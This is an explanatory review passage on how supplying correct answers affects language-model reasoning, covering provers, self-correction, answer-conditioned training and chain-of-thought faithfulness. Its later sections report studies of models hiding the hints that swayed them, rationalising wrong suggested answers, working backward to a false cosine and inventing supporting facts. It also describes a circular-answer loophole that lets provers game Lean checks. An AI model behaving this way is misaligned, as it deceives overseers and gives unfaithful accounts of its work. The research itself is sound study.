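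On the harder sets, the prover failed on most problems even when the general model, GPT-OSS-120B, had found the answer. Of the 340 PutnamBench problems that require an answer, the general model found the answer to 293, and the prover completed 19. On CombiBench, the general model found 32 of 45 answers, and the prover completed one problem. On FIMO, the general model found 43 of 70, and the prover completed none.

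Sun and colleagues got a similar result with answers from a stronger model. Goedel-Prover-V2 alone solved 7 of the 346 PutnamBench problems that require an answer, and 17 when GPT-5.4 supplied one. On 75 competition problems from 2026, too recent for either model to have seen in training, it solved 7 alone and 18 with GPT-5.4's answers. The prover had the same number of parallel attempts and the same automatic tools with and without the answers, so the answers probably caused most of the gain. But GPT-5.4 found the correct answer to 303 of the 346 PutnamBench problems, and the prover failed to prove about 94% of those answers.

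The gain may be exaggerated because models that aren't given the answer can exploit a loophole. Lean can check that an answer satisfies the statement, but not that a person would accept it as an answer. For the triangle problem, a model can fill the blank with "the smallest possible value of AB" and then correctly prove that this satisfies the statement. Sun and colleagues rejected these answers by listing which mathematical symbols an answer may use. Without that check, Goedel-Prover-V2 would have appeared to solve another 99 PutnamBench problems. A prover that takes this shortcut may fail a problem it could have solved, because it never searches for the real answer.

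Even a complete solution in ordinary language may not help a model that struggles to write Lean. *LEAP* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 tries at each of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model proved 20.0% of the easier problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones, whether or not its prompt included a correct informal proof. Including the proof raised the average success rate per try only marginally.

Provers have improved a lot since these comparisons. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) had proved all 672 PutnamBench problems by August 25, 2026, at an average cost of about $74 each. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), another test of formal proofs, four models scored 100% on October 29. The best models solve 48% of *CombiBench*. These scores don't compare performance with and without the answer, and such comparisons are scarce. Sun and colleagues counted 33 results on PutnamBench's Lean leaderboard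 with answers supplied and only two without. A prover that completes every problem can't score higher with the answers, though it might finish sooner. The paired results come from weaker provers, for which writing the proof was usually harder than finding the answer.

### The answer as a signal to stop

The correct answer can also raise a score without appearing in the prompt. In a self-correction experiment, a model answers a question, reviews its work and answers again. Some early experiments reported large gains, but the experimenters had checked the model's answers against the correct one and ended the process as soon as the model was right.

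*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-correction with and without the label (the correct answer), allowing up to two rounds of correction. When the researchers used the label to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the label and fell to 89.0% without it.

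A little algebra shows where the gain comes from. Let A₀ be the accuracy of the first answers and Aₜ the accuracy after t rounds. In each round, let k be the chance that a right answer stays right and r the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Then

Aₜ₊₁ = k·Aₜ + r·(1 − Aₜ).

Stopping at the right answer sets k to 1, because the model never gets the chance to spoil it. The formula then becomes

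Aₜ = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ(1 − A₀),

which *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives for a perfect check. As long as r is above zero, accuracy climbs to 100% with enough rounds, however poor the model is at finding its mistakes. Without the check, accuracy settles at r/(1 − k + r) wherever it started, so a model that starts above that level gets worse by "correcting" itself.

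GPT-3.5's results on GSM8K fit this well. With the label, wrong answers fell from 24.1% to 15.7% in two rounds, so r was about 0.19. If r was the same without the label, the first-round score of 75.1% implies that the model changed about 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. Those two rates predict a score of 74.5% after the second round, and Huang and colleagues measured 74.7%. The model could therefore have been revising wrong answers equally well in both conditions, but scored higher with the label because the label kept it from changing right answers.

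On multiple-choice questions, random guessing can look like self-correction. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. If a program instead made up to two random picks from the four remaining options after each wrong answer, it would fix half of the wrong answers and score 87.9%. Guessing alone could therefore produce almost all of GPT-3.5's gain.

Later experiments have tested whether revising an answer works better than starting again. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave 709 four-option mathematics questions to five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and let each revise its answers with no outside information. For four of the models, the results of revising were statistically indistinguishable from those of answering again. The fifth got slightly worse. Human volunteers who followed the same procedure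 improved from 83% to 88% on average. When Tao and colleagues told the models which answers were wrong, some models corrected them more often than a random reshuffle would have, and others less often. Telling a model that its answer is wrong can therefore prompt useful revision in some models, but a higher score after a retry doesn't show that it did.

How a model retries also matters. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compared two correction methods that told a model when its answer was wrong but not where the mistake was. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, a 3B Llama model initially scored 21%. A majority vote over ten samples, which didn't use the correct answer, reached 29%. Correcting the reasoning token by token reached 32%, and correcting whole thoughts reached 49%. Both correction methods used the same signal, so the signal can't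 explain the 17-point difference between them. Working on whole thoughts seems to make the search more effective.

Newer models can also improve their answers without any label. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B checked and revised its own solutions for up to 30 rounds. This raised the share of correct answers from 78% to 86% on PutnamBench and from 54% to 61% on FIMO. The limit that Huang and colleagues found in models from 2023 therefore does not apply to all models. However, the extra rounds required more computation, and a vote over the same number of fresh attempts might have improved the results as much.

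Letting a model retry until it reaches the right answer works like filtering training data for correct answers. It yields more sound solutions, but it doesn't make the accepted chains any more reliable. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right on each attempt, and a quarter of its right answers rest on flawed steps. Its first attempts give sound solutions to 30% of the questions. If it retries until its answer matches the label, and its attempts are independent, it eventually gets right answers to all of them and sound solutions to 75%. A quarter of the accepted chains are still flawed, the same share as among its correct first attempts. In practice the share may well rise, since the questions left for later rounds are the ones the model finds hardest, and more of its right answers to those will be lucky.

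In the Lean experiments, too, the answer only narrowed the search, and a compiler had to check that the steps were valid. This check was not enough by itself, so Sun and colleagues also had to screen out circular answers, and Liu and colleagues had to repair statements that were too weak.

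## How much can an answer tell a model about the steps?

Probability theory limits how much the correct answer can improve a model's reasoning. A model that used the answer perfectly would stop writing chains of reasoning that reach a wrong answer, but the answer would not make it favor sound chains over flawed ones that reach the right one. So its share of sound chains can rise by no more than its previous share of wrong answers. Discarding finished chains that miss the answer has exactly the same effect as this perfect use. Putting the answer in the prompt can do better or worse.

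### Perfect use of the answer

Suppose that a model given only the question q writes the chain c with probability P(c | q). By Bayes' rule, learning that the answer is a changes this probability to

P(c | q, a) = P(c | q) · P(a | q, c) / P(a | q).

Here P(c | q, a) means the result of Bayes' rule. Lee and colleagues use the same symbol for what a model writes when its prompt contains the answer, which may be different.

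The factor P(a | q, c) is the probability that chain c leads to the answer a. A finished chain states its answer, so this factor is 1 if the chain ends in a and 0 otherwise, which removes every chain that ends in a different answer. The equation divides the probability of each remaining chain by the same number, P(a | q), which is the model's accuracy on the question. A remaining chain that was three times as likely as another therefore remains three times as likely.

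A model might reach the right answer through sound steps 60% of the time and through flawed steps 10% of the time, and get the answer wrong the other 30%. Removing the wrong answers raises the share of sound chains to 60/70, or 86%, but it also raises the share of flawed chains with right answers from 10% to 14%. If the shares were instead 94%, 4% and 2%, removing the wrong answers would raise the share of sound chains only from 94% to 96%.

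If S is the share of sound chains and W is the share of wrong answers, the gain is S·W/(1 − W), which is never more than W. A model that rarely gives wrong answers therefore has almost nothing to gain. This fits the tiny changes Ling and colleagues measured on GSM8K, where their models were already near the maximum.

Among the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, keeping only those with a right answer would raise the error-free share from 55% (130 of 237) to 84% (130 of 154).

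These counts also suggest why certified answers didn't help models find the errors in the other 24 solutions with right answers. Before learning the answer, a reader should put the chance of an error at 45%. Learning that the solution's answer is right should lower that to 16%, which makes the reader less suspicious of these 24 solutions even though they contain errors. With the certified answer, the eight models flagged 8 percentage points fewer of the 24, but the uncertainty ranges from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so there may have been no change.

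### How many flawed chains survive

The answer is less useful for separating sound chains of reasoning from flawed ones when a flawed chain can easily reach it by luck. The table shows the share of sound chains among those that reach the right answer, assuming that sound chains always reach it and flawed chains end at one of the possible answers at random.

| Sound chains at first | 2 possible answers | 4 possible answers | 1,000 possible answers |
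|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 98% |
| 60% | 75% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 94% | 97% | 98% | 99.99% |

If a model rarely reasons through a question properly, nine in ten of its right answers would be lucky guesses when the only options are "proved" and "disproved", but almost none would be when the answer is a three-digit number.

Real mistakes aren't random, however. Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, and 16% of the solutions with right answers still contained an error. An error in a side remark doesn't change the answer, however many answers are possible, and a model may remember an answer it can't derive.

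*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines right answers that models reached by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or extending a pattern from a few cases, instead of the derivation the question called for. Eleven models solved competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, and a panel of models judged the 3,528 solutions. The panel flagged shortcuts in 8% of the right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44% of those from GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42.0% of the questions correctly and 33.1% both correctly and without a shortcut. Keeping only its right answers would raise that second share to 79%.

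Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2% of solutions to easy problems, 28% of solutions to competition problems and 37% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Removing wrong answers helps most on questions with many wrong answers, but a larger share of the right answers to those questions also relies on a shortcut.

A shortcut can consist of valid steps. In one flagged solution, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality, and found six consecutive primes with the right product. A number has only one prime factorisation, so these primes must be the correct answer. Ren and colleagues count the solution as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory rather than search. The panel also disagreed with human experts on about a quarter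 of the solutions used to check it, so the percentages are rough.

### Counting the bits

We can also measure what the answer contributes in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. When each chain states its answer, learning that the answer is a provides log₂(1/P(a | q)) bits about which chain the model would have written. That is 0.03 bits if the model is right 98% of the time, half a bit if it is right 70% of the time, and about 10 bits if it is right once in a thousand attempts.

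Averaging this quantity over all the answers that the model might give yields the entropy H(A | Q), a measure of how uncertain the model is about the answer. The average information that the answer carries about the chain, written I(C; A | Q), cannot exceed it, and the entropy in turn cannot exceed the logarithm of the number k of possible answers:

I(C; A | Q) ≤ H(A | Q) ≤ log₂ k.

A label of "proved" or "disproved" carries at most 1 bit of information on average. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, and a whole-number contest answer between 0 and 999 carries at most about 10.

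The limit applies to the average, so a single label can exceed it when a model is confident but wrong. If a model answers "proved" 99% of the time and the label is "disproved", that label carries 6.6 bits, while the limit for a two-way question is one bit.

Comparing these few bits with the thousands needed to store a long chain of text would be misleading, because most of those thousands encode wording. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) remark in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* that encoding how someone expresses an argument takes far more bits than encoding the reasons in it. Bits also don't measure how much effort an answer saves. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a reasoner with unlimited time would learn nothing from being told it, but a single number can save a real model a long search.

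More feedback raises the limit on how much a model can learn about the steps. *Re-Search* (2026) shows a similar bound for a game in which a player asks questions about a hidden solution: after T replies, each with k possible values, the player has learned at most T·log₂ k bits about the solution. Ten yes-or-no replies about separate steps could therefore carry ten times as much information as a single "disproved", although the bound does not guarantee that they carry any.

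### What 79 leaves open

The reverse-prime problem from Ling and colleagues has the answer 79. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a two-digit answer carries at most 6.5 bits of information on average.

Those bits identify the number to check. Reversing 79 gives 97. Four times 79 is 316, which reverses to 613, and five times 79 is 395, which reverses to 593. All three reversed numbers are prime, so 79 qualifies. This calculation doesn't show that 79 is the largest two-digit number that qualifies.

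Three quite different chains can end in 79:

- The model tries every number from 99 down to 80, rejects each one, and then tests 79.
- It rules out 80 to 99 all at once, because 5N begins with a 4 for each of them, and then tests 79.
- It tests 79 and declares it the largest without looking at any other number.

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of all three chains by the same factor, so a model that usually searches number by number will still do so, and one that tends to skip the comparison will still skip it. The last chain fits a category that Ren and colleagues call answer guessing, in which a model checks that a plausible answer fits the conditions but doesn't rule out the alternatives.

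A good solver might still find the number useful. Five times 80 is exactly 400, so asking why the search should stop at 79 could lead to the short argument. But the model has to supply that extra reasoning itself.

### Filtering does the same as Bayes' rule

If a model writes chains without seeing the answer and a filter keeps only those that end in the correct answer a, the kept chains are samples from the ideal distribution. The chance that the model writes a particular chain c and the filter keeps it is P(c | q) if c ends in a and zero otherwise. Dividing by P(a | q), the overall chance of keeping a chain, gives the formula from Bayes' rule. This holds as long as each chain determines its own answer.

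The filter is inefficient when the model rarely succeeds. Getting one chain takes 1/P(a | q) attempts on average, which is fewer than two for a model that succeeds 70% of the time but a hundred for one that succeeds 1% of the time. If the model never succeeds, the filter yields no chains.

The equivalence also holds only within a single question. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered chains pulls a model toward the ideal distribution for each question in proportion to the model's accuracy on that question. If every question gets the same number of attempts, one that the model solves 90% of the time contributes nine times as many chains as one it solves 10% of the time. The jump from 55% to 84% in the physics solutions also combines results across questions, so easier questions count for more.

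Zhou and colleagues extend the result to reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly tries problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. If only a right final answer earns a reward, each update pushes the model's reasoning toward the same ideal distribution, again more strongly on easier questions. GRPO, a widely used version, scales the weights differently, but the ratio between the 90% question and the 10% question is still nine to one. So this kind of training, too, does not directly favor a sound chain over a flawed one that reaches the same answer.

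### A prompt is not a filter

Bayes' rule selects among the chains that the model would have written without the answer, whereas a model prompted with the answer writes new text. In the books and web pages that a language model learns from, text that follows a known result often explains or justifies it, and need not resemble the work of someone who found the result without knowing it beforehand. The model may imitate such explanations. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) notes more generally that chains produced by prompting are not guaranteed to follow the ideal distribution.

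In the training experiment by Lee and colleagues, a student model learned much better from answer-blind chains than from answer-prompted ones. They attribute the harm to drawing chains from P(c | q, a) instead of P(c | q). But they kept only the answer-blind chains that reached the correct answer, so by Bayes' rule those chains also follow P(c | q, a). The harm must come from the difference between these filtered chains and the ones the model writes when it is told the answer.

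Phan and colleagues measured such a difference in a model they called the guide, which they trained to write chains with the answer in view. The training favoured correct chains that the answer-blind model would also have been likely to write. At first the chains sometimes shrank until they were empty, because the method gave short chains too much weight. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but the guide then learned to copy the answer-blind model almost to the end and give the correct answer, whatever answer the reasoning had led to.

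In one run, the guide differed from the answer-blind model by about 0.9 bits over all of the reasoning and by about 61 bits over the final answer. The guide therefore changed the final answer while leaving the reasoning almost the same, whereas perfect use of the answer would change the reasoning and let the final answer follow from it.

*Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) nonetheless uses a prompt to approximate the ideal distribution, because training a separate model for it would be expensive. It argues that a model with the answer in its prompt can use the same text at each step as the ideal model, namely the question, the answer and the earlier steps. That is true, but the two models may still assign different probabilities given that text. The prompt also has to tell the model not to reveal that it has seen the answer, an instruction that a filter would not need.

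### TRICE: keeping the search blind

TRICE, the training method that Phan and colleagues propose, avoids most of these problems by drawing nearly all its chains without showing the model the answer. They treat the chain as a hidden variable, one missing from training data that contains only questions and answers, and aim to raise the total probability of the right answer over all possible chains. It follows mathematically that each training step should average over chains from the ideal distribution.

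The method stores one chain for each question. The first may come from a prompt that includes the answer. In each later round, the current model attempts the question without the answer, and its chain replaces the stored one only if it succeeds. The model then trains on the stored chains that reach the right answer. This filters chains by correctness but keeps earlier successes, so a hard question doesn't drop out of training each time the model fails it. A refinement also uses failed attempts, and it makes them less likely when the model is already fairly accurate.

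Phan and colleagues tested TRICE with PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They trained only a set of numbers placed before the prompt, not the model itself. On 27 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE averaged 72.8%. A plain filter with several attempts per question scored 64.6%, and the self-taught reasoner, which uses chains written with the answer in the prompt for questions the model fails, scored 62.0%.

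On GSM8K, the plain filter scored highest, at 77.9%, compared with 74.7% for TRICE and 53.5% for the self-taught reasoner. TRICE reached 77.7% when it started from examples in the GSM8K training set instead of chains the model had written. The self-taught reasoner also trained for longer on a fixed set of chains, so its low scores don't isolate the effect of showing the answer.

These results concern only final answers. By the end, TRICE had found a valid rationale for about 99% of the training questions in both sets, but Phan and colleagues call a rationale valid if it reaches the right answer. They noticed that some of these rationales were right for the wrong reasons, and they did not score the reasoning itself. By Bayes' rule, we should not expect either TRICE or the plain filter to remove such rationales.

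### RAVR: putting the answer in the prompt

Sampling a model's reasoning without showing it the answer is of little use on questions it almost never solves. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) therefore also samples reasoning with the answer shown. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *RAVR*. They argue that it is often easier to explain why an answer is correct than to find it, and they prove that conditioning on the answer raises the expected value of the reasoning.

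The proof depends on how they define value. They let s(c) be the model's own probability of giving the reference answer after writing chain c, so a chain has a high value if it makes the right answer likely. If μ is the average of s over answer-blind chains, the average under the ideal distribution is

μ + Var(s)/μ,

where Var(s) is the variance, which measures how much s differs from chain to chain. The variance is never negative, so the average cannot fall. It rises whenever some chains lead to the answer more reliably than others.

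The result is correct, but it assumes that the chains come from Bayes' rule, whereas RAVR gets them from a prompt. It also assumes that good reasoning is reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. In the example where 60% of chains are sound, 10% are flawed but reach the right answer and 30% reach a wrong answer, μ is 0.7 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The expected value rises to 0.7 + 0.21/0.7 = 1, a perfect score, even though one chain in seven is still flawed.

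Lin and colleagues say that conditioning on the answer makes sound reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely. The first claim holds whenever sound chains lead to the answer more often than the average chain does, which is usually a safe assumption. The second holds for flawed chains as a whole in this example, since most of them end in a wrong answer, but it fails for the flawed chains that end in the right one.

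A small experiment suggests that giving a model the answer in the prompt can lead it to reasoning it misses without the answer. Lin and colleagues took 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times in a row, and gave it the answers. For more than half of them, it then wrote reasoning that GPT-5 judged to be coherent and free of any sign that the model had seen the answer. One question asked which of ten energy sources runs closest to full capacity. Without the answer, the model chose hydroelectric power and overlooked its dependence on the water supply. When given the answer, geothermal energy, it discussed that dependence and gave better estimates for both sources.

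That is a real improvement in the explanation, but it is less clear what it implies about the model's ability to derive the answer. The question mostly tests knowledge, and a coherent account of why geothermal energy is reliable doesn't show that the model could have found the answer that way. Eight failures also don't prove that the model can't answer a question. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails eight times in a row 43% of the time.

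During training, RAVR gives the model the answer and prompts it to think aloud toward that answer as if it were solving the problem for the first time. This reasoning earns a reward only if it makes the answer more likely than the reasoning the model writes without seeing the answer does on average. Training then moves the model's unaided reasoning toward the rewarded reasoning, while the model also continues to practise without the answer.

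Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on one of two datasets and tested it on six benchmarks without supplying any answers. After training on general questions, it averaged 44.8% with RAVR and 43.5% with GRPO, the best of the four alternatives. After training on mathematics, it averaged 45.0% with RAVR and 44.3% with the best alternative. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where RAVR scored 40.9% and the best alternative 35.4%. RAVR with 8 attempts per question also matched or beat GRPO with 24, which supports the claim that the answer makes useful chains easier to find.

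These are modest gains in one small model's ability to solve problems unaided, and Lin and colleagues did not measure whether the steps became sounder. On mathematics, the model did slightly better when they removed the part of the training that pulls blind reasoning toward the monologues. They say this is because answers to mathematics problems do little beyond flagging errors and preventing overthinking, so the model reasons much the same way with or without them.

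Zhou and colleagues try to correct for the gap between the prompt and Bayes' rule. They worried that a model with the answer in its prompt would take shortcuts, such as copying the answer into its reasoning, so they train it on chains that a model wrote without seeing the answer, giving more weight to those that usually lead to a right answer. When the trained model later writes chains with the answer in its prompt, they weight each one by how often it leads to a right answer and by how likely the model without the answer would have been to write it. A chain that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer should score poorly on the second measure. Exact weights would recover the ideal distribution, but they vary wildly for long chains, so the method uses a smoothed version that introduces some bias.

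A 4B model trained with the method on about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, which came with reasoning by stronger models, averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks. The average was 48.2% when the chain-writing model's prompt left out the answer, and 51.4% when the 4B model was trained on the original reasoning alone. So including the answer made the additional chains more useful for training. Part of the benefit may come from the coding problems, where the answer is a whole program and can contain far more information than a three-digit number.

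## What does a model do differently when it can see the answer?

A model that can see an answer often works toward it instead of deriving it. In one experiment, a model given the right answer checked its work less often and almost never mentioned having seen the answer. When the answer is wrong, some models reject it on calculations they can do themselves, but accept it on questions of knowledge and argue for it.

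### Reasoning written after the answer

The order of answer and reasoning mattered in the earliest work on chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, the reasoning and then the answer. Google's PaLM 540B solved 57% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 18% when the examples gave only answers. The team then put the answer before the reasoning in each example, so one about tennis balls would open with "The answer is 11" before adding 5 and 6. With these examples, PaLM and a second model, LaMDA 137B, did about as well as with answer-only examples.

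A language model writes from left to right, and each word can depend only on the text before it. If the model writes its chain c before its answer a, the probability of the two together is

P(c | q) · P(a | q, c).

If it writes the answer first, the probability is

P(a | q) · P(c | q, a).

In the second product, the chain comes after the answer, so even a perfect chain can't help the model choose it. The examples could still have helped the model use relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested this possibility, but the examples evidently did not help.

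The answer in this experiment was the model's own guess, which was usually wrong. When the prompt gives the correct answer instead, the model still writes its reasoning steps after the answer, so the steps did not produce it. They could still be sound, because the model can read the question and could work through the problem from scratch.

### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

A model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it writes first. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut off a large model's chains of thought partway and asked for the answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

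They also planted mistakes in the model's written reasoning. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the planted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that this wasn't an option and chose 4.67%. The model clearly relied on the written reasoning in this case.

Reasoning also helped the model most on the algebra problems. Its accuracy there rose from 28% to 43% with a chain of thought, while on the easiest science questions it scored 96% with or without one. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on its chain of thought when it can't do the task without one. If so, giving the model the answer to a hard problem could make it rely less on its chain of thought, as it does on easy problems, because it would have the conclusion before it starts reasoning.

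Later work found that other models' answers were similarly independent of the chain of thought. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the chain changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Replacing the chain with an incorrect one changed answers more often, and on one task it changed more than half of them for every model. So a model may not need its chain to reach an answer, but may still change that answer when given a chain that supports a different one.

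### Following a hint and mentioning it

Researchers measure the effect of a visible answer by asking a model the same question with and without a hint. The influence rate is the share of hinted runs in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The acknowledgement rate is the share of those switches in which the chain of thought mentions the hint as something that affected the answer. The two rates can vary independently, so a model that rarely switches may still leave the hint out of its chain of thought every time it does.

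Miles Turpin and colleagues established this design in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They either suggested an answer or rearranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). These cues shifted the models' answers, but the models gave plausible explanations that didn't mention them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

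*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. The models' average influence rates were between 20% and 45%, and their acknowledgement rates were between 40% and 90%.

How often models acknowledged a switch depended heavily on the hint's stated source. They acknowledged 36% of switches when the hint was attributed to their own choice in an earlier conversation, 54% when it was attributed to a Stanford professor, and 79% when it was attributed to unauthorized access to the answer key.

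These rates depend heavily on the judging method. For the same 10,276 switches, one automatic judge found acknowledgement in 70% and another procedure found it in 83%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model. The influence rate is more reliable because measuring it only requires comparing two answers.

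The result also depends on which text the judge reads. Reasoning models write a long private reasoning trace before the reply that a user sees. In a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 88% of the traces but only 29% of the replies. GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its replies. Someone who read only the replies would think the model had reached the answer by itself. Models not trained to reason this way seem to disclose even less. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that three reasoning models described the hints that swayed them much more reliably than models such as GPT-4o.

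### When the hint is correct

Young used only wrong answers as hints, which makes it easy to attribute a changed answer to the hint. But a developer who supplies the label gives the model the correct answer. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) compared correct and incorrect hints on 445 puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. They added a developer's note stating that the correct answer was (A), which was true for 146 puzzles and false for 299. They examined every chain of thought, including those where the answer didn't change.

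| Condition | Chain mentions the note | Chain rechecks its work |
|---|---|---|
| No note | – | 62–63% |
| Note is right | 1.4% | 45.2% |
| Note is wrong | 94.6% | 99.7% |

The model had solved all but one of the puzzles without help, so a correct note contained nothing it couldn't work out itself. That could explain why it hardly ever mentioned the note. But the note still affected what it wrote. The share of reasoning chains that included a recheck fell by 17 percentage points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

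Cornish and Rogers counted a recheck when the chain contained a phrase such as "double-check" or explored another arrangement of the objects. This measures what the model wrote, which may differ from what it computed. A model that skips a recheck loses a chance to catch a mistake, which could matter more on harder puzzles, where the first attempt more often contains one. Scores based on similarity to the question, like those in the pilot by Ling and colleagues, might not reflect the missing recheck.

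Models also seem less open about correct hints than about wrong ones when the hint changes their answer. Researchers repeated the hint tests in 2026 and found this pattern in all thirty models they tested, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Part of the gap comes from questions that a model fails once but would solve on a second try, because it may not have used the hint on those. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes solved without a hint, the median gap fell from 34 to 19 percentage points.

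### When the supplied answer is wrong

Whether a model accepts a wrong answer depends largely on whether it can work out the right one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested this by adding "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong, to questions that the model answered correctly without it. Tulu, an open model, accepted the suggestion on 90% of arithmetic questions when it had to answer immediately, but on only 1% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, reasoning first lowered the rate only from 96% to 65%.

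A calculation gives the model a result that conflicts with a wrong suggestion. Thinking longer about a fact it recalls only partly may not produce such a result. On knowledge questions, the reasoning chains that accepted a wrong suggestion did not mention it either. A keyword search flagged 2 of 109 such chains from Tulu and a related model, but neither referred to the suggestion.

Cutting the reasoning short also makes models easier to sway. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models mathematics questions with misleading hints. More of the models' answers changed when they were told to skip their working or keep it within a fixed length.

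When DeepSeek-R1 accepted a wrong answer, it sometimes kept its correct steps and contradicted them at the end. In 31 of the puzzles with a false note, it switched from the right answer to (A), and it mentioned the note in 30 of them. In one puzzle, it correctly worked out that a raven was second from the right, which made (B) the answer. It then suggested that "second from the right" might have another meaning, stated that (B) was correct under the standard reading, and answered (A).

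Such a chain at least lets a reader see the problem. In the earlier experiments with students' wrong answers, models instead altered a step so that the chain ended at the required answer. The research post *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes a third response. When experimenters manipulated the internal activity of Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model, to push it toward a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false facts to support that answer.

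Training can get a model into the habit of justifying an answer it has already given. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) examined small models trained to give the answer before the reasoning. As training went on, the models learned to make the reasoning justify the answer. When the answer was wrong, the reasoning moved further and further from what the question required.

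### Tracing a backward calculation

The experiments described so far infer what a model does from the text it writes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined the computation directly, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace hard-to-interpret parts of the model with an approximation built from features, which are units that each respond to a recognizable concept, such as a number or an operation. For a single prompt, they can then graph how the features influence each other and the model's output.

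The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required finding the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly, and later multiplying it by 5. They told the model that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. In the graph, the value the model wrote for the cosine came from the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had in effect divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine, which is actually about 0.755.

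Two further tests support this reading. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model wrote a chain of reasoning that ended at the new one. But on an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model took the square root of 64, got 8, and reached the correct answer whatever the user had suggested.

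This is unusually direct evidence of working backward, but it comes from a few prompts and one model that is now old. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the method captures only a fraction of the computation and that the approximation may introduce artifacts. Understanding one graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and the graphs did not show why the model relied on the suggestion.

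Another method takes less effort and covers many more questions, but in less detail. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes, which are small programs that predict something about a model from its internal activity. For each question, they hinted at every option in turn, including the correct one, and kept only the chains that did not mention the hint.

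A probe applied before the model began reasoning predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the entire chain of reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the chain did better than GPT-5-nano. The decision to follow a hint therefore seems to be at least partly made before the reasoning begins, and a reader of the chain can miss it.

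Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. It succeeded at the start of the chain, but its accuracy fell to nearly chance in the middle before rising again near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its final answer. But for two of the models, the probe could identify the hinted option at the end even when the model gave a different answer.

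### When working backward is legitimate

Mathematicians often know a result before they can prove it, and this doesn't make the proof invalid. In the square root problem, a model could likewise start from the suggested 4 and divide it by 5 to get 0.8 as a candidate for the square root of 0.64. It could then check the candidate against the question by squaring it, which gives 0.64. The same division produced the false cosine, but the model had no such check for the cosine and wrote the number down anyway.

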